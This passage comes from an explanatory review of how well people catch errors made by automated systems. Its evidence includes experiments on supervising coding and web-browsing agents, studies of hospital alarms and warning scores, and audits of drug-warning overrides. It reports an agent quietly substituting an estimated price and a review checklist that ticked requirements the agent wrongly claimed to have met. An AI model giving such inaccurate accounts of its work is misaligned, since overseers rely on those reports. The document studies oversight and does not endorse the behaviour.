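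Training in how AI fails has not solved the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, a more general system than the ones at issue here. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. Again there was no group without AI, but the result fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that working in a team does not remove it.

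### Supervising a coding agent

Most of these experiments recorded people's mistakes but not how they checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked the checking. Its 36 participants each supervised an AI agent on six tasks that involved writing short Python programs. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements.

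A coding agent can do far more than a benefit rule, but the silent defects were the kind of mistake a simple rule might make. In a billing task, for instance, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total. The researchers had told participants at the start that the supplied tests covered only basic functions.

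Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 61%. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high for programs with a missed defect as for programs in which they had fixed the defect, so a supervisor would have learned almost nothing about whether a defect remained by asking reviewers how sure they were.

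Few of the misses came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started a task with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
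| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. More attempts failed at the third stage than at any other. In 23 attempts, people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work, without any idea what might be wrong. In five others, they had the evidence on the screen but did not understand it. An employer who recorded only whether a check took place would have counted 92% of these attempts as supervised.

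Time spent on a task was a better sign of careful work than confidence was. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Neither gaze patterns nor smartwatch measurements were reliable signs of careful work. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were informative only when compared with their own usual ratings.

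Beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill. Participants caught 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling task, where the program wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Because the results varied so much across the six defects, the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to how often people would catch other defects.

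After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often. Their confidence stayed as high as before. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, one correct program is enough to undo most of the effect of a visible failure.

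No participant wrote the programs without the agent, so nobody can say whether they would have made fewer mistakes alone. It seems quite possible that the beginners would have made more.

### Whether it is a mistake to look away

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed faults alone do not show complacency. A person with several things to watch has to divide attention between them, and should look at a reliable system only occasionally. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will therefore miss some faults. To call the person complacent, a researcher must work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki thought researchers had skipped this step in their experiments.

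A simple calculation shows the force of the point. Suppose a fault on a gauge stays visible for 10 seconds, and the operator glances at the gauge every 30 seconds. The operator will see one fault in three, which happens to be the catch rate of the constant-reliability groups in 1993. Whether that is too few depends on what each glance costs. When glances are more than 10 seconds apart, a glance is worth making if

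faults per second × seconds visible × loss per missed fault > cost of a glance

If a fault occurs every ten minutes and shows for ten seconds, the chance that one is showing at any moment is 1 in 60. A glance that takes a dollar's worth of attention away from other work is therefore worthwhile only if a missed fault costs more than 60 dollars. If a gauge's faults cost 40 dollars each, an operator who never looks at it is not making a mistake, even though they will miss every fault.

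Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of this in their 2010 review. They defined complacency as monitoring that falls below some standard and visibly affects performance, so a missed fault alone doesn't establish it. They also accepted that the best possible rate of looking is hard to specify for a realistic task, but argued that researchers can measure directly how much people look and compare it with a reasonable standard. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers whose automatic aid failed to warn of a conflict between aircraft. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who noticed it.

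In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Verifying each diagnosis required a known set of readings, so the researchers could count how many of them each person looked up. People generally looked up too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that missed faults are the only evidence researchers have. It is less convincing on whether people are being irrational. Someone needs a full set of readings to be certain, but certainty may not be worth the time if the aid is almost always right. The 1993 experiment is better evidence on that question, because the group with variable reliability caught 82% of the faults with the same gauges and the same other tasks. Unless that group steered worse or mismanaged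 the fuel as a result, the groups with constant reliability could have looked more often without doing much worse on their other tasks.

Most participants who missed a defect in the main coding experiment rated themselves confident that the program met every requirement. They had not knowingly accepted a risk, whereas someone who sensibly decides that a thorough check is not worth the time should know that the work may contain mistakes. Some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment did describe making that choice deliberately, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

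A reviewer's choice can also be reasonable for the reviewer and still bad for other people, as in the pay models. For a claimant with a false debt notice, it matters little whether the clerk was careless or correctly judged that checking wasn't worth the effort. It matters more to the employer, who can correct a clerk's mistaken beliefs with information but has to change the job or the pay if the clerk is right.

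### Real error rates and real stakes

Experimenters plant far more errors than most systems make, because otherwise they would wait too long for results. A researcher needs roughly 100 errors to estimate a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. At the benefit agency's error rate of 0.5%, collecting that many would take 20,000 decisions, or 1,000 hours of work at three minutes per decision. In the coding experiment, two thirds of the programs were defective, and the engine-gauge system missed at least one fault in eight. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested more reliable systems and found that people became worse at detecting failures as reliability rose. Catch rates from ordinary experiments are therefore probably higher than people would achieve with a system that is wrong one time in a thousand.

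People who know they are in an experiment also become suspicious in a way that a clerk doing routine work does not. One of the programmers who did badly in the first round told Dissanayake and colleagues that knowing it was an experiment "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

Low stakes have the opposite effect, making participants check less than they would in real work. A missed error in an experiment doesn't cause a real crash or send anyone a false debt notice. Another programmer said the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

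Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied rarity and real stakes together in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The real stakes of clinical work had not made up for the rarity of cancer, though some of the gap may come from interruptions in the clinic that the test session lacked. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the test session would have overestimated how many of these cancers its radiologists would catch in the clinic.

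## Trials of changes to alarms and reviews

An organisation that knows its staff miss errors can change the alarms, who receives them, or how reviewers work. Much of the evidence on whether such changes reduce harm comes from hospitals, which already record deaths and emergencies. Few of these studies are randomised, though, and death rates also change for reasons unrelated to alarms.

### Letting short dips pass

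A patient's blood oxygen often dips and recovers before a nurse can reach the bed. A monitor can avoid alarms for some of these dips by waiting before it sounds or by setting its alarm limit lower. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* simulated both changes with 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients. The table gives the expected number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day.

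| Alarm limit | 20-second delay | 40-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 28.8 | 17.5 |
| 87% | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| 85% | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 81% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Doubling the delay removes 44% of alarms when the limit is 85%. Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% removes 83% of alarms at the shorter delay. A longer delay skips brief dips even if they are deep, while a lower limit skips shallow dips even if they last for an hour. This kind of simulation does not measure how many of the silenced alarms a nurse should have answered.

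Doctors and nurses at Stanford's children's hospital tried delaying low-oxygen alarms, with shorter delays for lower readings. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for an intensive care unit and a cardiac unit. An earlier conference poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), lists the settings. In one of them, an oxygen reading of 80–89% had to last 60 seconds before the monitor sounded, 70–79% had to last 30 seconds, and 60–69% had to last 15 seconds. Below 60%, the alarm sounded immediately. The team also relaxed the limits for breathing rate and extra heartbeats, but kept a separate alarm for a child who stops breathing.

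The study compared four weeks before the change with four weeks after it and another four weeks two years later. There was no control unit. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit. In its summary of the project, Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, reports a 74% reduction at two years.

Another pair of figures quoted for the project shows alarms falling from about 60,000 to about 26,000, or by 57%, which is less than the fall in the medians. Part of the gap arises because a few children whose monitors sound constantly add many alarms to the total but barely affect the median patient day. The means on the poster also fell by less than the medians, from 19.1 to 6.2 alarms a day in intensive care (68%) and from 25.7 to 8.7 in the cardiac unit (66%).

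The means still don't match the quoted totals. With about 2,000 patient days in each period, the means imply 39,000 to 52,000 alarms before the change and 12,000 to 17,000 after it, depending on how the days were divided between the two units. But the poster covers only three kinds of alarm: oxygen, breathing rate and extra heartbeats. One plausible guess is that the monitors also sounded roughly 9,000 to 14,000 other alarms in each period, which the new settings didn't affect. The means and totals would then agree, and nurses would have heard a little under half as many alarms as before, a smaller reduction than the medians suggest.

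The evidence on safety is weaker. Yang and colleagues found no increase in emergency-team calls, emergency transfers or "code" events, in which a patient's heart or breathing stops. Such events are rare, so a real increase could easily be missed. If the new settings raised a unit's expected number of codes from 10 a year to 15, the increase would be no larger than the typical chance variation between two years. The study also compared a period in the summer of 2019 with one in the autumn of 2020, after the pandemic had started. In a survey, nurses said they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report better sleep.

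UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, changed only the alarm limit. *Beyond the beeps*, its own account in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on two units where monitors had sounded 58 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day. Staff lowered the oxygen limit from 92% to 88% at almost no cost, which cut alarms by 70% and delayed detection by 11 seconds. UCSF justifies the change partly by saying that 70% of the old alarms never led to "true clinical deterioration", but it also gives 70% as the share in which oxygen stayed above 88%. If the two figures are the same measurement, UCSF counted alarms as unnecessary because oxygen stayed above the new limit. Data on what happened to the patients would then still be needed to show whether 88% is safe.

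Patient Safety Solutions reports that failures of the heart and breathing leads were the second most common cause of alarms at Texas Children's Hospital. After staff switched from three leads to five and lengthened an alarm delay, alarms per bed fell by 28.5%. Better leads are probably the safest way to reduce alarms, since an alarm about a loose lead contains no information about the patient.

Reducing alarms prevents harm only if staff respond faster to those that remain. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) describes a research programme in which a team worked with a hospital task force to reduce alarm notifications. Nurses then reported having to delay a response less often, and staff answered simulated critical alarms faster. Measured response times are better evidence than a survey, because staff can feel less burdened without responding any faster. They don't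 measure harm, but a hospital can collect them in weeks, whereas it might wait years for enough cardiac arrests to compare.

### A silent score

The CONCERN trial tested a silent warning that showed each patient's risk as a colour. Software estimated the risk from the notes and measurements that nurses entered during their shift. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check and write more often, so the estimate can reflect their concern before the vital signs change much.

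According to NEJM Journal Watch, the investigators randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death for every 250 admissions. Patients in units with the score also went home sooner.

Randomisation makes this much stronger evidence than the Stanford alarm project, because a general improvement in care over the same months would have reached both groups and so cannot explain the gap. But the trial randomised 74 units, not the 60,000 patients individually, so a few units with very sick patients could have landed in the comparison group by chance and made its death rate higher from the start. A 42% difference is also very large for a change in what a screen shows, and the true effect may well be smaller. Even half that effect would make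 the display worthwhile, because it requires so little of staff.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a second randomised trial, which covered 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A classifier read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and sent a report and a warning straight to the physician if the patient seemed likely to die. In the group with warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the group without them. Both trials tested systems that only predict, so any benefit came from what staff did with the prediction.

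### Calling the team automatically

A warning can reach a nurse who is too busy to act on it, or too junior to summon help without a doctor's agreement. Some hospitals therefore send the warning to a rapid response team, a group of critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards.

The best-known score for this purpose is the Epic Deterioration Index, from the health-records company Epic. It is a fairly simple statistical model, although news reports call it AI. Every 15 minutes, it combines 31 measurements into a number from 0 to 100. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, first adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It then decided that a score of 60 or more should alert the response team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

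Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied the result in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the group's hospitals. The share of stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Nahass and colleagues compared patients before and after the change, without randomisation. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The later patients were therefore probably somewhat less ill to begin with, and the adjustment can correct only for differences that hospitals record. The new system may also have changed who counted as high-risk. If staff began to measure vital signs more often, more brief peaks in the score would have been recorded in patients who were not very sick. Including these patients in the high-risk group would have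 lowered its death rate even if the system saved no one.

The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that the calls alone explain the fall in deaths. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% fall in the odds of death is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, compared with 12.2 more stays with a call. If the calls alone were responsible, they would have saved one life for fewer than four extra calls. The researchers credit the whole package, including staff training and greater awareness, and the senior author said that the algorithm alone had not produced the benefit.

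Stanford Hospital used the same score but sent the alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then met briefly and went through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a cohort study of 9,938 patients, reported a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a combined outcome of response-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This result is hard to compare with the New Jersey one because the Stanford study counted a response-team call as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey the extra calls were the treatment. A hospital could improve its result on the Stanford measure by being slower to call for help, although nothing suggests that this happened.

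The score's accuracy also limits what any route can achieve. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that, at the chosen threshold of 65, the score's precision and sensitivity were both about 20% for predicting an emergency 6 to 18 hours ahead. About four in five alerts were therefore false by that standard, and even a team that answered every alert at once would have had no early warning of about four in five emergencies.

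A smaller, older study found results in the same direction as the New Jersey study and has the same weakness. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas in a British hospital before and after monitors began sending abnormal readings directly to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524 and more often led to treatment with fluids, antibiotics and drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The record of treatments is useful because it shows how the notifications could have affected patients.

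St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania, sends high scores to a remote centre where a nurse monitors all patients on three screens. The network told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway as hospitals recovered from the pandemic.

*AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, from Mount Sinai in New York, describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units. The software created alerts for all the patients but sent them for only some. The withheld alerts identified patients who would have triggered a response, so researchers could compare them with similar patients whose alerts were sent. They concluded that the alerts allowed earlier intervention. The units were not randomised, but any organisation phasing in a new detector could use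 the same method and randomly choose which offices get the alerts first.

### Planted weapons

Trials of alarms test whether staff respond. The problem is harder in airport security, because a screener may look at X-ray images for years without seeing a bomb.

With threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it. These pictures are sentinel items, the planted errors from the economic models. They are easier to use here because the weapon exists only on the screen, whereas a benefit agency has to stop its false notices before they reach claimants.

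The method lets the airport estimate the catch rate, which it could not do otherwise. A screener who sees ten planted images a day provides 100 answers in two working weeks, enough for a useful estimate. As with other planted errors, though, a high score may mean only that the screener has learned to recognise the stored pictures.

Planted images might also improve detection, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. Wolfe and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2007 with simulated baggage, interrupting long stretches of rare targets with short sessions in which targets were frequent and people got immediate feedback. This kept people willing to report a target when targets became rare again. The likely drawback is more false alarms, each of which means opening a bag and delaying the queue.

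Screening simulated bags differs considerably from working at a busy checkpoint. To find out whether planted images help screeners catch real weapons, an airport would have to switch the images off for a random group of screeners, then send testers with hidden weapons past both groups. Higher scores on the planted images would not be enough to show that screeners catch more real weapons.

### Paying for independent judgement

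Employers can also change what they pay reviewers for. Researchers argued that ordinary incentives encourage people to rely on AI advice even when their own judgement would be better. They designed a payment scheme to counteract this, and in a behavioural experiment with 180 participants it significantly reduced overreliance. Badly designed incentives, however, could distort people's behaviour and make decisions worse.

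This goes further than the simulations of sentinel pay, whose reviewers followed a formula, because real people changed their behaviour when the pay changed. But relying less on advice may not reduce errors, since reviewers who reject more of it will also overturn some correct decisions. An employer who tries such a scheme would need to count both the errors prevented and the correct decisions overturned.

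### A faster display with the same misses

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested Cachon's advice to make inspection easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that browses the web. Reviewers had to decide whether a finished answer was right, given a long record of how the agent reached it.

In the first study, 12 employees of a technology firm used the agent's existing display, which lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant remarked that the agent was not using the official website but trusted the answer anyway.

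The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that linked each statement to a screenshot, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart encouraged this most because it showed little except the process.

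For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, in a balanced order. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
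| Time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new display, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that the whole gain came from good answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a catch rate of 54%, but with the new display those who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong.

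One likely reason is the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a tick. A reviewer who relies on such a list is partly checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it. A benefit agency would make the same mistake if its review screen showed "income verified" because the rule had run, without showing the clerk the income record.

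The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a real improvement or decline in the catch rate. The time saved on the errors people found is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes the possibility of no change. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. In the pay models, reviewers check more when checking is easier. These participants instead seem to have used most of the benefit to save time, which is reasonable for someone who feels surer of the answer.

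### What each change costs in staff time

The changes differ more in their demands on staff than in the price of the software. They also address different kinds of lapse.

| Change | Staff time | Lapse it could mend |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or less sensitive alarms | Saves time every day after a short set-up | Not acting, where too many alarms are the cause |
| Silent risk score | A glance, plus any extra visits to patients | Not noticing |
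| Automatic call to a response team | About 12 more stays with a call per 100 high-risk stays | Not acting, and no power to act |
| Planted errors | Time to review each planted item | Not looking, and not noticing |
| Pay that discourages overreliance | More time on each case, if it works | Not looking |
| Checklist display | Saved 12 seconds per answer | Not noticing, though the catch rate did not rise |

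Alarm delays are the easiest change to justify by saved staff time alone. If all 36 beds in Stanford's children's intensive care unit were occupied, the fall in the mean number of alarms would spare staff about 465 alarms a day, or nearly four hours of work at half a minute each. The hospital can spend those hours on patients, but fewer alarms don't guarantee that it will.

Checking planted errors takes little time at an airport, where a screener needs a few seconds per image, but more where each check is slow. At three minutes each, the roughly 105 false notices a day in the sentinel example would take the benefit agency's clerks more than five hours a day. The agency could plant far fewer if it only wanted to measure the catch rate and not base pay on it. Five a day would test the clerks 100 times in a month of working days.

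The automatic call takes the most time from skilled staff, but it is the only change in the table that helps someone who has noticed a problem and cannot fix it. A benefit agency could adopt a version in which, if ten claimants telephoned on the same day about the same deduction, the software would page a manager with the authority to halt the deductions. A call-centre worker would not have to persuade the technical team first. The manager would have to be on duty and obliged to answer, as a response team is, or nobody would act on the page.

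## Records and surveys of systems in use

Hospital software logs the alarms that monitors raise and the drug warnings that doctors dismiss. These logs cover far more events than any trial and come from ordinary working days. They record a lot about the machines, but much less about how people responded or whether anyone was harmed.

### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. In 31 days the monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Drew and colleagues report this as 187 audible alarms per bed per day, counting only occupied beds, about 66 on an average day. Across all 77 beds, the rate would be 160.

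Two newer alarm counts come from Australia and Germany. Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues (2023) counted 600,452 monitor alarms in a 27-bed unit in October 2019 (*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*). *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* covers eight Berlin units and 26,890 patient-days between September 2019 and March 2021. The table gives the figures on a common basis where possible.

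| Place and period | Alarms counted | Alarms per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, March 2013 | Monitor alarms with a sound | 187 (mean) |
| San Francisco, March 2013 | All monitor alarms, including silent messages | about 1,250 (mean) |
| Australia, October 2019 | Monitor alarms | 978 (mean) |
| Australia, October 2019 | Monitor and ventilator alarms | about 1,260 (mean) |
| Berlin, 2019–2021 | Alarms from monitoring devices | 119 (median) |

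The Australian monitors raised either five times as many alarms as the Californian ones or about a fifth fewer, depending on whether silent messages count as alarms. Tronstad and colleagues do not separate silent messages from other alarms. The Berlin figure is a median, so it is not directly comparable with the means. A hospital that compares its own alarm count with a published one can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

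Four nurse researchers working with Drew judged 12,671 of the San Francisco alarms, all for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, and found 88.8% of them false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. Alarms for these six rhythms made up about 3% of the alarms that sounded, so 88.8% is not the false alarm rate for intensive care in general, although people often quote it that way.

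Even a true alarm may not need a response. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, and 502 were true. One patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself, accounted for 334 of those. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines apply, and all 12 were life-threatening. Excluding the patient with the implant, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms signalled an episode that long.

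Staff could have prevented some of the excess alarms. One patient with a lasting irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody raised the heart-rate limit from 130 beats per minute or silenced the alarm for the already known rhythm. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, without which the software can misclassify a paced beat as a dangerous one.

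The San Francisco figures cover the alarms but not how nurses responded to them. Tronstad and colleagues report that staff "actioned" 5% of the monitor alarms, but they do not define the word, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many alarms needed action. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. If 5% of the Australian alarms were actionable, staff may have acted on exactly the alarms that needed it, but if 23% were, they left at least 78% of the actionable alarms unanswered.

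Monitor logs can also omit staff responses. In the newborn unit described in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, two thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The log could not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had turned up the oxygen. This is one reason the link between alarm numbers and alarm fatigue remains poorly measured. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept the link but have no agreed way to measure the fatigue.

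### Overridden drug warnings

Prescribing software provides a clearer record of how people respond to warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another one, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction warnings in 2020. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

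Overriding a warning may be the right decision, because the patient may have taken the drug safely for years or there may be no better drug. A 92% override rate therefore does not imply a catch rate of 8%. Someone has to review the patient's record and judge the decision to tell good overrides from bad ones.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, judges considered between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Allergy warnings were the least useful, since at least 63% of their overrides were judged appropriate in every study that assessed them. The share ranged from 12% to 88% for warnings about kidney function. For drug interaction warnings, two studies of intensive care from 2016 and 2017 found shares of 0% and 82%. Judges within a study usually agreed closely, so most of this spread probably comes from differences in the warnings or in the criteria. A hospital therefore can't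 use another hospital's figure to estimate how many of its own overrides are mistakes.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction warnings issued between 2009 and 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings, and reviewers considered 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that sample were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of all warnings, roughly a third of the raw override rate. But the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may have been more careless than their colleagues or may have seen more useless warnings.

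The override rate is only an indirect measure of harm. HealthLeaders describes a study of 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between July 2016 and April 2017. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from the drug. If that compares the rates per override, the inappropriate 18% accounted for about 57% of the overrides associated with harm, and the appropriate ones for the rest. A doctor can be right to override a warning even if the patient then has a bad reaction, because every alternative may have been worse.

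Other studies found little harm. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care and identified seven harmful drug events, which were more likely when the override was a mistake. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that a hospital's new commercial software produced many more warnings and overrides than its old system. The researchers examined 43 overrides of warnings about drugs that doctors should never combine, and found no harm. This is only mildly reassuring about the worst case, because if 3% of such overrides caused harm, a sample of 43 would still contain no harmful ones about a quarter of the time.

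Doctors also seem to override selectively. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% of the rest. Doctors who had stopped reading the warning would have dismissed it about equally often for both groups. Past use does not prove that the drug is safe for a patient, though, so some of the overrides for previous users may have been mistakes.

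Sometimes staff override a warning because the warning itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. It also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened the record, and they were right to dismiss it. A sudden rise in overrides of one warning can be a sign that the software is broken. According to CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, the researchers in the Boston study recommended suppressing warnings that doctors appropriately override.

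The warning log can also overstate how often doctors follow warnings. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* found that many doctors who appeared to accept a warning placed the same order again. The researchers therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. The reasons doctors type in are also hard to verify. In Medina, the most common reason, given for a third of overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". An override with careful monitoring may be good medicine, but the log does not show whether anyone did the monitoring.

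### A sepsis alert tested from outside

Epic, which makes the deterioration score used in New Jersey and at Stanford, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and often fatal response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

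Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given many of the patients with both sepsis and an alert timely antibiotics. The alert identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. One in 38 is a more useful figure than one in eight for a hospital that wants to know what the alert adds to its doctors' own judgement.

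Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but the Michigan test found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to Epic defining the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, whereas the alert is most valuable for cases they have missed.

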